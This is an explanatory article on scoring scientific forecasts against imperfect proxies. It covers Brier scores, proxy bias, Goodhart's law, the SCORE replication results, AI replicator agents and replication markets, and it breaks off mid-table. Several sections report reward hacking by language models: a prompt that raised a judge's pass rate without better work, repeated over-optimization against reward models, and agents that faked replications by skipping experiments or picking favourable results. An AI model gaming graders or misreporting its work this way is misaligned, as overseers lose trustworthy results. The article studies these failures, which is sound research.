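# Scoring scientific estimates when the truth arrives late or never

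## What goes wrong when an estimate is scored against a stand-in for the truth?

Forecast scoring grades predictions by comparing them with what later happened. It developed in meteorology, where the comparison is easy. If a forecaster gives a probability of rain for Tuesday, everyone can see on Tuesday whether it rained. Scientific claims are seldom this easy to check. The truth may not be known for years, or ever, so people who want to grade scientific judgements in the meantime have to compare them with something else.

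A claim is a checkable statement drawn from a study, such as "the school programme raises test scores". An estimate is a number that someone offers about the claim, such as a 0.7 probability that it is true, or a 4-point gain in scores. The ground truth is the fact that the estimate is about, whether or not anyone ever learns it.

That fact may arrive late. If the claim is about marks at the end of secondary school and the programme is for six-year-olds, the answer is a decade away. The fact may also arrive only in part. A second trial in forty schools measures the gain in those schools, on that test, with some chance error, but the claim was about schools in general. Or the fact may never arrive. No child goes through the same year both with and without the programme, and most published claims never get a second trial. *Replication Markets* (Liu, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) describes a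 US defence programme that wanted confidence scores for some 3,000 publications and expected about 250 to be tested on new data. Some economic quantities also stay hidden, even afterwards. *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies* (Patton, 2004) lists the true rates of inflation and unemployment (as opposed to the announced ones) and the volatility of a share price.

Whoever runs the scoring picks a proxy, an observable result that stands in for the truth. Four kinds of proxy are in use or being tested. The first is a replication, which tests the same claim with new data. Replications are slow, so forecasts of them are sometimes used instead. The second is a later meta-analysis, which pools many studies of the same effect and whose pooled figure can count as the answer. The third is held-out data, which analysts set aside before an analysis and use only to check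 its result. The fourth is peer methods, which need no outcome and score a report by its statistical relation to the reports of other people or models.

The proxy becomes part of the resolution, which is the rule for when an estimate is scored and whether it counts as right or wrong. For the school claim, the rule might be "true if a second trial finds a statistically significant gain". A forecaster who accepts that rule is predicting the result of the second trial.

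### Scoring when the truth does come out

Suppose the truth will be known, and a forecaster believes the claim with probability 0.7. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better. A report of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is false, so the forecaster expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. For any other report r, the expected score is 0.21 + (r − 0.7)², which is worse.

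A scoring rule is proper if forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the penalty were the gap between the reported probability r and the outcome, instead of the square of that gap. For someone who believes the probability is 0.7, the expected penalty would be 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r. This falls as r rises, so they would do best to claim certainty. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". They credit John McCarthy with the first clear statement of the general condition, in 1956.

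The usual baseline for a Brier score is 0.25, which a forecaster gets by always saying 50%, whatever happens. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* that the best attainable score depends on the questions, since a perfect forecaster expects 0.25 on events with an even chance but 0.09 on events with a one-in-ten chance. Average scores therefore compare people fairly only if they answered the same questions. Proper rules can also rank inaccurate forecasts differently. If the true probability is 0.7, a forecast of 0.79 has a better expected Brier score than one of 0.6, but the 0.6 has a better expected score under the logarithmic rule, which is also proper.

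Many studies of scientific forecasting also report an AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen success was rated above a randomly chosen failure. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Because AUC depends only on the order of the ratings, a high AUC shows that a forecaster can rank true claims above false ones, but not that the probabilities are accurate. For example, someone who gives 0.9 to every true claim and 0.8 to every false one has an AUC of 1, but if half the claims are true, their Brier score is 0.325, which is worse than the baseline.

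### A yes-or-no proxy that makes mistakes

If the truth is hidden, the same forecaster might be scored against a proxy that comes out "true" for 5% of false claims and "false" for 20% of true ones. A second trial could easily have these error rates, since luck sometimes produces an apparent gain where there is no real one, and a trial with too few pupils misses some real gains.

The forecaster still believes the claim with probability 0.7. The proxy can come out "true" because the claim is true and the proxy is right (0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56), or because the claim is false and the proxy is wrong (0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015), so the total probability of a "true" result is 0.575. The Brier score is still a proper rule, but for forecasts of the proxy's result, so the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 0.575 rather than 0.7.

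| Report | Expected Brier score against the truth | Expected Brier score against the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 (the actual belief) | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| 0.575 | 0.226 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Even with a proxy that most researchers would be glad to have, the honest forecaster scores worse than someone who answers 50% to everything.

With these error rates, the best report for any belief p is 0.05 + 0.75p. Someone certain that a claim is true should report 0.80, and someone certain that it is false should report 0.05. The best report equals the belief only at p = 0.2, where the two kinds of mistake cancel. *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum* (Liu and Chen, 2018) describes a faulty proxy by these two rates alone and shows that it carries no information when they sum to 1. The best report is then the same number whatever the forecaster believes. When the rates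 sum to less than 1, an organizer who knows them can correct the scores.

Shading a report from 0.7 to 0.575 may do little harm if every forecaster does it and every reader knows the error rates, because readers can then convert the numbers back. It does harm when only some forecasters shade, because they then tend to score better, and when readers take 0.575 as the probability that the programme works. Witkowski and colleagues prove that squared-error scoring against a proxy is strictly proper only if the proxy's expected value equals the true probability, but they doubt that strategic forecasters would know a proxy's bias well enough to use it. That seems right for a person answering a few dozen questions. But an agent that gets thousands of scores back and drifts toward whatever has scored well will reach 0.575 without knowing any error rates.

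### Noise and bias in numerical estimates

Random error in the stand-in does less harm when the estimates are of an effect's size. Suppose the programme really adds 4 points, Ana's estimate is 5 and Ben's is 8. Their squared errors are 1 and 16. Nobody knows the true effect, so the organizers use the result of a second trial, which equals the true effect plus a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 6, or a variance of 36. Ana's expected squared error is now 1 + 36 = 37 and Ben's is 16 + 36 = 52. Both are much worse than before, but the gap between them is still 15.

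If x is the estimate, θ is the true effect, and the proxy equals θ plus an error that averages zero, has variance σ² and is unrelated to x, then the expected squared error against the proxy is (x − θ)² + σ². The second term is the same for every forecaster, so this kind of error, called noise, does not change how they rank by expected score.

Ana beats Ben only in expectation. On this one claim, Ben scores better whenever the trial overshoots by more than 2.5 points, which happens about one time in three if the errors are bell-shaped. Over 25 such claims with independent errors, he comes out ahead about 2% of the time. Ranking forecasters reliably against noisy trials therefore takes more claims and a longer wait. The noise level also has to be the same for every forecaster. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) warns that a proper scoring rule does not guarantee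 a correct ranking when it differs. If Ana's trial had been small, with an error variance of 100, and Ben's large, with a variance of 4, her expected score would be 101 and his would be 20, so Ben would be expected to score better despite his worse estimate.

The result also depends on squaring the errors. Patton worked out which penalties preserve the ranking when the proxy is unbiased but noisy. The absolute error, which analysts often choose because it is less sensitive to extreme values, does not. It is smallest at the median, and the median of a lopsided proxy can be wrong even when its mean is right. Patton studied the squared daily return on an asset as a proxy for its variance. Even with normally distributed returns, the forecasts that minimized commonly used penalties ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it. This explains why studies that used several penalties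 had kept finding different forecasts to be best.

Bias is error that does not average out. Suppose the second trial uses a test that resembles the programme's own exercises, which adds 3 points to the measured gain. Its expected result is now 7. Ana's expected score is (5 − 7)² + 36 = 40 and Ben's is (8 − 7)² + 36 = 37, so Ben scores better although his estimate is further from the truth. The best possible report is 7, which includes the proxy's full bias. More trials with the same test would reduce the 36 but not the 3-point bias, which would make the wrong ranking more certain. Organizers also can't assume that a standard proxy is unbiased. *Volatility Forecast Comparison with Biased Proxy and Related Test Statistic* (Nagata and Oya, 2012) argues that realized variance, the usual stand-in for volatility, probably fails Patton's condition.

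The yes-or-no proxy's errors in the last example also act as bias. Even if they occur at random from claim to claim, they shift the proxy's average away from the true probability, except where that probability is 0.2.

### When the forecaster can move the proxy

In April 2026 an anonymous trader on the betting site Polymarket bet $119 that the temperature in Paris would pass 64 degrees Fahrenheit on a given day. The site settled the bet using one sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport. That sensor recorded a sudden spike that no other station in the area recorded, and the trader made $21,398. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reported that the French weather service had filed a complaint about possible tampering, and that users of online forums suspected someone had heated the sensor with a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. The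 police had not proved anything when the story ran. Polymarket switched to a single sensor at another airport.

If the suspicion is right, the problem was that the scored agent could influence the proxy, not that the proxy was noisy or biased. The thermometer may have been excellent. Warming a sensor takes far less effort than warming Paris, and in science, too, it is easier to change the proxy than the truth. A forecaster who advises on the second trial of the school programme can suggest a test that flatters it, or a threshold for "success" that the trial is likely to clear.

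A forecast can also change the outcome it is scored against. A widely read forecast that a programme will fail, for example, might lead schools to run it half-heartedly. The theory of proper scoring rules excluded such cases from the start. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) notes that McCarthy's 1956 paper explicitly assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. A forecaster who believes an event has probability 0.7, and reports that, expects a Brier score of 0.21. If the forecaster can push the probability up to 0.95 and then honestly reports 0.95, the expected score improves to 0.0475 because the event has become more predictable. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules do not deter this sort of manipulation.

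Scoring can also discourage honesty when predictions affect outcomes. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) prove that the report with the best expected score then generally differs from what the forecaster believes after making it. For yes-or-no questions where the prediction has limited influence, they can design rules that make this gap as small as desired, but they show that this is impossible for more than two outcomes. Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of many Covid-19 cases that prompts social distancing and so proves wrong, while a forecast of few cases prompts no distancing and proves wrong too. They propose asking for two forecasts, one with distancing and one without. This makes a correct answer possible, but they prove that the classical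 rules still do not reliably encourage forecasters to report it.

### Why optimization makes bias and influence worse

An agent cannot predict the noise in a proxy, so it can benefit from noise only by luck, and organizers who pick the best scorer out of many should expect that scorer to do less well next time. Bias is constant, so an agent can learn to match it. If the proxy has bias b, the expected squared error of an estimate x against it, apart from noise, is (x − θ)² − 2b(x − θ) + b², where θ is the true value. In a crowd of forecasters who guess too high about as often as too low, the middle term helps some and hurts others, and a low score still usually goes with a small error. But an agent that adjusts its reports to lower its score moves steadily to x = θ + b, where it has the best score available and an error of b. A check of the proxy on the original crowd would have correctly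 shown a respectable correlation with the truth, but that result would not apply to an agent that had adjusted to the proxy.

This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several ways this happens, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains two of them. In the regressional kind, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so the top scorer is partly lucky, and a statistician can allow for that. In the extremal kind, optimization pushes reports out of the range where the correlation held. This is harder to foresee because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes two more. In one, long answers may tend to be good because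 informative people write more, so selecting for length produces longer answers that are no better. In the other, the agent actively manipulates the proxy. The paper suggests that its own models were too weak to do this but that later ones will manage it.

How much harm a proxy does depends on the kind of errors it makes. A constant added to everyone's score, like the σ² in Ana's and Ben's scores, makes no difference, as Wahi (2026) observes in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. Errors matter when they favour behaviour that optimization can reach. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how often the gap between proxy and goal is very large. Pushing the proxy too far may be merely useless for the goal or may harm it, and harm is more likely when very large gaps are frequent.

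The experiments mostly involve training language models, with a reward model, a second network trained to imitate an expert's grades, as the proxy. They concern the quality of answers, so they apply to scientific estimates only by analogy, but the pattern is consistent. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that under strong optimization the proxy score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. Wahi cites a smaller case from a system in commercial use. A revised prompt, which included the automated judge's preferred vocabulary, raised the share of explanations the judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0%. The system's job was to find defects, and its precision at that did not change.

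*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) tried an obvious remedy, refreshing the proxy. When the reward model learned only from the expert's numerical grades, the language model over-optimized against it within 200 training steps. New expert grades corrected the reward model, but the language model over-optimized again within another 200 steps. This happened in every round. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written comments was considerably more resistant to over-optimization.

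## How good a stand-in for the truth is a replication?

Replication is the most direct of the four kinds of proxy. The broadest evidence on replication in the social sciences comes from SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2019 to get confidence scores for thousands of publications. The main results came out in April 2026. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed to Build Trust* (2026), Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, describes the goal as finding out whether automated indicators of research credibility were possible. Replications supplied the results DARPA needed to judge such indicators.

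The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that 865 researchers took part in the programme. The Center, a US non-profit, sampled claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing, and coordinated the replications. Two teams, repliCATS and Replication Markets, collected human forecasts of which claims would replicate. Three others, led from Pennsylvania State University, the University of Southern California and the company TwoSix Technologies, built software to make the same predictions. The Metascience Lab at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest organized reanalyses of existing data.

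*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,500 of the papers were eligible for replication. Teams started replicating 198 of them and finished 164, or about one eligible paper in nine. The eligible papers were a random sample, but the finished ones were not, because a paper was replicated only if a team with the right skills, time and money came forward.

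### Same data or new data

SCORE separated three checks that people often confuse. Reproduction runs the same analysis on the same data. Robustness testing runs other reasonable analyses on the same data. Replication tests the claim on new data.

Reproduction catches coding mistakes, typing errors and bad record-keeping. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers and found it available for only 144. They tested 143 papers, some with data rebuilt from other sources. In 53.6% of these, every statistic came out as published. In 73.5%, the results were at least approximately the same, meaning within 15% of the original effects or within 0.05 of the original p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call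 a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. A p-value could therefore change from 0.04 to 0.06, making the result non-significant, and the result would still count as approximately the same.

Missing data and code probably explain many of the failures to reproduce results. The Center for Open Science reports approximate reproduction rates of 91% when authors had shared both data and code, and 38% when analysts had to rebuild the dataset. But even a perfect reproduction is weak evidence that a claim is true. If researchers tried twenty analyses and published only the one that gave the result they wanted, repeating that analysis on the same data will give the same result.

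Robustness testing would catch some of these cases. Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, gave the data from 100 studies to 457 analysts, at least five for each study, and asked them to test one claim from each study in whatever way they thought best. Of the 504 reanalyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or nothing conclusive, and 2% found the opposite effect. All the analysts reached the original conclusion for 34 of the 100 claims. Effect sizes agreed less closely than conclusions, with 34% within 0.05 standard deviations of the original and 57% within 0.2. These figures may overstate robustness, because the team left out studies that failed an initial reproduction check and the analysts had seen the original papers. But some analysts may have been keen to find a different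 result, which would bias the figures the other way.

A cheap reproduction probably can't replace an expensive replication, because the three checks seem to measure different qualities. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (Abatayo et al., 2026) reports that they are only weakly related, with pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. The correlation between robustness and reproduction is probably wrong, because selection for one check depended partly on passing the other. But the results by field also suggest that the checks measure different things. Education had the highest replication rate (63%) and the lowest reproduction rate (25%), while economics had the lowest replication rate (43%) and nearly the highest reproduction rate (70%). Education's rates rest on very few papers, only 13 for replication.

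### Thirteen definitions of success

SCORE's replication teams used the original materials where they could, put their plans through peer review, and registered their analyses in advance. They tested 274 claims from 164 papers, all of them positive findings. Tyner and colleagues found that 55.1% of the claims replicated by the most common criterion, a significant result in the original direction. The figure is 49.3% if each paper counts once, however many of its claims the teams tested.

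The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications (correlations run from −1 to 1). Some shrinkage was bound to happen because journals mostly publish significant results, and a study is more likely to reach significance when chance has exaggerated its effect. A new sample will therefore tend to show a smaller effect.

Tyner and colleagues then applied twelve other published criteria to the same evidence, and success rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The criteria can disagree about a single claim. For example, a claim with SCORE's median values would have a correlation of 0.25 in an original study of 206 people and 0.10 in a replication with 545.

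| Criterion | Papers that passed | Result for the imagined claim |
|---|---|---|
| The two studies pooled together give a significant effect | 75% | Pass |
| The new effect is not significantly smaller than one the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 69% | Pass |
| The new effect is in the range predicted from the original, allowing for chance error in both | 51% | Pass, narrowly |
| The new effect is significant and in the original direction | 49% | Pass |
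| The new effect is inside the original study's 95% confidence interval | 39% | Fail |
| The new data are more than ten times as probable with an effect as without one | 35% | Fail |
| The original effect is inside the replication's 95% confidence interval | 29% | Fail |

Not every criterion suits every study, so the rates cover somewhat different sets of papers. But the imagined claim passes four tests and fails three on the same evidence. Which test to use depends on what the reader needs to know. A head teacher who wants to know whether a programme helps at all can use the significance test, while an official budgeting for a 4-point gain needs to know whether the effect is really that large.

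The criterion for replication is part of the rule for resolving a forecast, and it can affect the score more than the forecaster's skill does. Someone who gives every claim a 0.75 chance of replicating expects a Brier score of 0.19 if the organizers use the pooled test, and 0.42 if they require the original effect to fall inside the replication's interval. "Will it replicate?" has no definite answer until someone names the criterion, though most researchers seem to mean statistical significance. In SCORE, the teams' own opinions on whether a finding had replicated correlated at 0.98 with the significance test, whereas the median correlation between pairs of criteria was 0.51.

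Organizers can avoid a cut-off by asking for the size of the effect and scoring the squared error against the replication's estimate. As with Ana and Ben, this works if the replication's error is due to chance, but not if the replication is biased.

### How much one replication should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives how much a replication's result changes the probability that a claim is true. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. The replication's power is its chance of success if the claim is true, and its false-positive rate is its chance of success if the claim is false. A success multiplies the odds by power / false-positive rate, and a failure multiplies them by (1 − power) / (1 − false-positive rate).

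If there is no effect, a replication using the usual significance test has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the claimed direction. If the replication has 95% power, a success multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.95 / 0.025 = 38, and a failure divides them by about 20. A claim that started at 50% goes up to 97% after a success or down to 5% after a failure.

SCORE's replications had even higher median power, 99.6%, to detect an effect as large as the original one, but most of the original effects were too large. A study of 545 people is almost certain to detect a correlation of 0.25, but it has only about a 65% chance of detecting one of 0.10, the median in the replications. That median includes replications of false claims, so the real effects behind true claims are probably larger on average, and the realistic power is probably between 65% and 99.6%.

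| Probability before | After success, 95% power | After failure, 95% power | After success, 65% power | After failure, 65% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 1% | 87% | 8% |
| 50% | 97% | 5% | 96% | 26% |
| 80% | 99% | 17% | 99% | 59% |

Lower power hardly changes the meaning of a successful replication, but it makes a failed one much less informative. With 65% power, a claim that was 80% likely to be true before its replication failed is still more likely to be true than false. Lower power also makes overall replication rates hard to interpret. SCORE's 49% replication rate would fit a literature in which half the claims are true and replications have 95% power, but also one in which three-quarters are true and replications have 65% power.

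The false-positive rate is uncertain too. If chance were the only source of error, replications of claims with no real effect behind them would give significant results in the wrong direction 2.5% of the time. In SCORE, this happened for 9.7% of all papers. Some of these may be real reversals, where the original study had the wrong sign or the effect differs between populations. Others may come from flaws in the replications, which could just as easily push results in the claimed direction. If false claims replicated 10% of the time and power were 65%, a successful replication would raise the probability that a claim is true from 20% to only 62%, instead of the 87% implied by a 2.5% false-positive rate.

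### When both studies share a flaw

So far, a claim has counted as true if the pattern it describes is real. But many claims also say what causes the pattern, and they can be wrong about that. Suppose the evidence for the school programme is that schools that chose it score higher than schools that did not. Ambitious head teachers may be more likely to choose the programme, and their schools might have done better without it. A second study with the same design in another region will find the same gap, because that region has ambitious head teachers too. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may share confounds, faulty measures or other weaknesses, so that researchers misinterpret a result that replicates.

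Suppose that, before the second study, there is a 40% chance that the programme works, a 20% chance that the gap comes only from the head teachers, and a 40% chance that there is no real gap. If the study has 95% power to detect a gap from either source, a success raises the probability that the programme works to 66% and the probability that the gap comes only from the head teachers to 33%. The programme is still twice as likely an explanation as the head teachers. More replications with this design can rule out chance but nothing else, so the probability that the programme works will never pass two-thirds. Assigning schools to the programme by lottery would separate the two explanations.

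A replication can also fail even when the claim is true, because it always differs from the original in some way. Tyner and colleagues cite a 2009 study of US political behaviour that used President Obama as a stimulus. A team repeating it now could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. The right choice depends on why Obama mattered to the original result, which the team may not know. They therefore describe calling a study a replication as a theoretical commitment, which can be wrong.

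### Earning credit without being right

An agent that earns credit when its claims replicate can succeed without discovering anything, by making claims that nobody doubts, such as that older pupils score higher than younger ones on the same test. If it also forecasts the replications, these easy claims will improve its Brier score too. Nor is a high replication rate a clear sign of good science, because exploratory work is expected to produce many false leads and an occasional big reward, as Tyner and colleagues point out. Organizers can limit the gaming if they sample the claims, as SCORE did, or if they reward an agent only for improving on an uninformed forecaster's prediction about the same claim.

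The agent can also word its claims loosely. "The programme affects test scores" is true whether the scores go up or down. On SCORE's figures, dropping the direction from every claim would have raised the success rate from 49% to 59% of papers. If a replication fails, a vague claim also lets the agent argue that the new study tested something else. Researchers often make this argument in good faith, so the abuse is hard to spot.

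The best defence is to settle the exact claim, the design and the analysis before anyone collects data. SCORE's teams registered their plans and invited the original authors to help review them. Including the authors helps make the test fair when only their reputations are at stake, but if their pay depended on the result, reviewing the plans would give them a way to influence the proxy.

An agent can also exploit lenient criteria. The pooled test counts the original result as evidence for itself. If the replication of the imagined claim had been only as large as the original study and had found a correlation of exactly zero, the pooled effect would still have been significant. An agent that exaggerates its first result can therefore secure a pass before the replication is run. Checking whether the new effect falls inside the original confidence interval favours small, imprecise studies.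 An original correlation of 0.4 in 30 people has an interval from about 0.05 to 0.66, so most positive correlations would confirm it. Holding an agent's pay in escrow until the replication is finished, or offering bounties for failed replications, does not remove these weaknesses if the criterion stays the same.

### AI systems as replicators

AI agents that could carry out replications would let organizers check far more claims. But a replicator may make the same mistakes as the agent it is checking. Suppose an AI agent's false claims come from mishandled data, and a replicator built on the same model has a 40% chance of repeating the mistake and so confirming the claim. The replication's false-positive rate rises from 2.5% to about 42%. With 95% power, a successful replication then raises the probability that a claim is true from 50% to 70%, rather than to 97%. If the model makes the same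 mistake every time it checks that claim, a second success adds no further evidence.

Most tests of AI replicators have measured reproduction, which is narrower than replication. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues, 2026) tested two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, on published studies. Both reproduced a large share of the findings, with Claude Code doing substantially better. However, subtle changes in the prompt's framing could nudge the agents into searching for an analysis that confirmed the expected result. Whoever writes the prompt can therefore influence the verdict, perhaps unintentionally.

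*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the full task. It used 39 claims from SCORE, of which 20 had met the criteria for a successful replication and 19 had not. Agents had to extract the details of the original study, look for new data where these were available online, plan and run the analysis, and decide whether the claim held up. They were good at running analyses but had trouble finding data. The models tested, including GPT-5 and o3, are now well behind the best, so newer models may have less trouble with this. An agent's final verdict counts as correct if it matches the human team's, so any errors by the human team become errors in the answer key.

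In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), Falck, Sabri and colleagues trained an agent called Faraday to replicate papers. Faraday is a fairly small model that uses a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, to write code. For each task, they removed a results figure from a well-known paper on machine learning or on AI applied to science. Faraday then had one hour, using a seventh of a graphics chip, to run the experiment, scaled down if necessary, and reproduce the figure. They trained Faraday on 242 tasks and tested it on 68 others, which all came from papers on AI applied to science.

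The training reward came from a judge, also GPT-5.5, which examined the code and the record of each attempt. It scored how closely the figure matched the original, how well the results supported the paper's claim, how faithfully the experiment followed the paper, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether the agent cheated. By these scores, Faraday outperformed both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks.

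To check whether the scores reflected good replication, Falck and colleagues asked experts to rank some of the same attempts. Agreement was 0.19 between the judge and the experts, 0.30 between pairs of experts, and 0.66 between two runs of the judge. On this scale, 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. These were difficult cases, chosen because this judge and a simpler one disagreed about them, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. In another check, experts preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases where the judge had given it a strong advantage. Still, the judge agreed with itself much more than with the experts, so it probably has stable preferences of its own, which an agent can learn to satisfy.

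Some of the attempts looked successful without testing the claim. One paper had used an evolutionary search to discover better coding agents, and a rival system skipped the search and wrote the "discovered" agent itself. In another case, GPT-5.5 steered a network toward the expected behaviour and then selected a favourable version of it. Faraday ran the real experiment both times, but Falck and colleagues picked these examples from the tasks where its lead was largest. Across the training tasks, Faraday did better than its rivals on experimental depth, support for the claim and resemblance to the figure. It did only about as well as Claude on following the method and not cheating.

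The main problem with using such a system to score claims is that its reward favours agreement with the paper. An attempt gets a higher reward if its results support the published claim and its figure looks like the published one. This makes sense for teaching an agent to carry out experiments that are known to work. A system that judges doubtful claims would also need practice on claims that fail, like the 19 in ReplicatorBench, and would need to be rewarded as much for correctly finding that a claim fails as for correctly finding that it holds. Falck and colleagues do not present Faraday as such a judge. It failed to replicate several results that they are confident were sound, and they do not treat its failures as evidence against the original papers.

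## How well can people forecast which findings will replicate?

SCORE's teams completed replications of only about one in nine eligible papers. Asking researchers to predict the result of a replication is much quicker, and their predictions could stand in for replications that nobody runs. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* (Viganola and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea of betting on scientific results to the economist Robin Hanson, who asked in a paper whether gambling could save science. Several teams have since used betting to predict replication results, usually alongside a simple survey.

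### How a replication market works

Traders in a replication market buy and sell contracts. For the school programme, a contract might pay one point if a second trial finds a significant gain, and nothing otherwise. Someone who gives the trial a 0.7 chance of success should be willing to buy at 0.50 and sell at 0.90. The price at which trading settles is therefore a rough estimate of the group's probability that the trial will succeed.

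Organizers give each trader an endowment of points, so nobody risks their own money. Because a trader in a small market might find nobody to trade with, organizers also provide an automated market maker, a program that is always ready to trade and raises the price a little with each contract it sells. *Are replication rates the same across academic fields?* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2020) describes SCORE's first markets, in which each trader started with 100 points and the market maker used a logarithmic rule. A trader who pushes the price up from p to q under this rule spends 100 × log₂[(1 − p)/(1 − q)] points and makes a profit of 100 × log₂(q/p) points if the replication succeeds.

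Suppose the price for the school trial is 0.50 and Ana believes the probability is 0.7. She can buy 58.5 contracts for 32.2 points, which pushes the price up to 0.60. If the trial succeeds, she collects 58.5 points, a profit of 26.3, and if it fails, she loses the 32.2. She could also buy more.

| Ana pushes the price to | Contracts bought | Cost in points | Profit if the trial succeeds | Profit she expects |
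|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 58.5 | 32.2 | 26.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.70 | 122.2 | 73.7 | 48.5 | 11.9 |
| 0.75 | 158.5 | 100.0 | 58.5 | 10.9 |

Her expected profit is highest if she stops at 0.70, her actual belief, because her profit is the improvement in the logarithmic score from the old price to the new one, and the logarithmic score is a proper scoring rule. The organizers pay for that improvement, but on a contract that starts at 0.50 they can't lose more than 100 points.

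In practice, the price is only roughly the traders' average belief. Ana would have to tie up most of her points to move this price to 0.70, so she will probably stop earlier if she also has views on twenty other claims. A cautious trader will also stop earlier. Traders with more points left have more influence on the price.

Prediction markets on replications pay traders after the replication results are known. In *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), each trader had two weeks to bet $50 in points. The organizers paid out in gift cards, and unbet points earned nothing. Most SCORE claims were never going to be tested, so its organizers voided the contracts on those claims and raised the payouts on the others.

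### Surveys and structured groups

Researchers can ask each person for a probability in a survey and average the answers, which costs less than running a market and gives similar results. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pools four forecasting projects and finds a correlation of 0.85 between market prices and survey averages. However, the same people took part in both and always filled in the survey first. Chandrashekar and colleagues cannot rule out that surveys do better when a market follows them, and recommend a study that randomizes the order.

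In the pooled data, the markets had a significantly smaller average absolute error than the surveys (0.384 against 0.423). But absolute error favours extreme forecasts, as the first section showed, and market prices are more extreme than survey averages. Replacing the average survey forecast with the share of respondents who thought success more likely than failure, which also gives more extreme numbers, lowered the survey's error to 0.39. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' data, the evidence for the market's advantage was suggestive by absolute error (p = 0.011), but there was no significant difference by Brier score (0.22 against 0.24, p = 0.415).

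The repliCATS team took a third approach, which lets forecasters talk to each other. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023) set it out in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*. It has four steps, with the acronym IDEA:

- Investigate: each member of a small group reads the claim and the paper, then privately gives a lowest, a highest and a best estimate of the probability that the claim will replicate, with reasons.
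- Discuss: the members see each other's numbers and reasons, and question them.
- Estimate: each member privately gives a second set of numbers.
- Aggregate: the organizers combine these with a formula.

A formula combines the estimates, so nobody has to give in to the group. Asking for a lowest and a highest estimate is meant to make people think of why they might be wrong. In workshops, a group took less than half an hour on average to assess a claim, and the team got through 3,000 claims in 18 months.

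In an early trial of this method, five groups of five people judged 25 claims. Their combined judgements were right for 84% of the claims, with an AUC of 0.94. Fraser and colleagues advise caution about these figures. Most of the claims and most of the judges came from psychology, and the replication results were already public, so some judges may have known the answers.

### The record before SCORE

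In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first test of replication markets, which covered 44 psychology findings that a large project was replicating. Gordon and colleagues have complete data for 40 of these. If a value above 0.5 counts as a prediction that a finding will replicate, market prices were right for 28 of the 40 and survey averages for 23. Since 25 of the findings failed to replicate, predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than the survey.

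The table adds this comparison for six projects that ran both a market and a survey on replications. The "constant guess" column gives the accuracy of someone who predicted the same result for every finding and happened to pick the more common one.

| Findings | Number | Replicated | Constant guess | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 63% | 70% | 58% |
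| Experimental economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 54% | 75% | 67% |
| Social science in *Science* and *Nature* | 21 | 62% | 62% | 86% | 86% |
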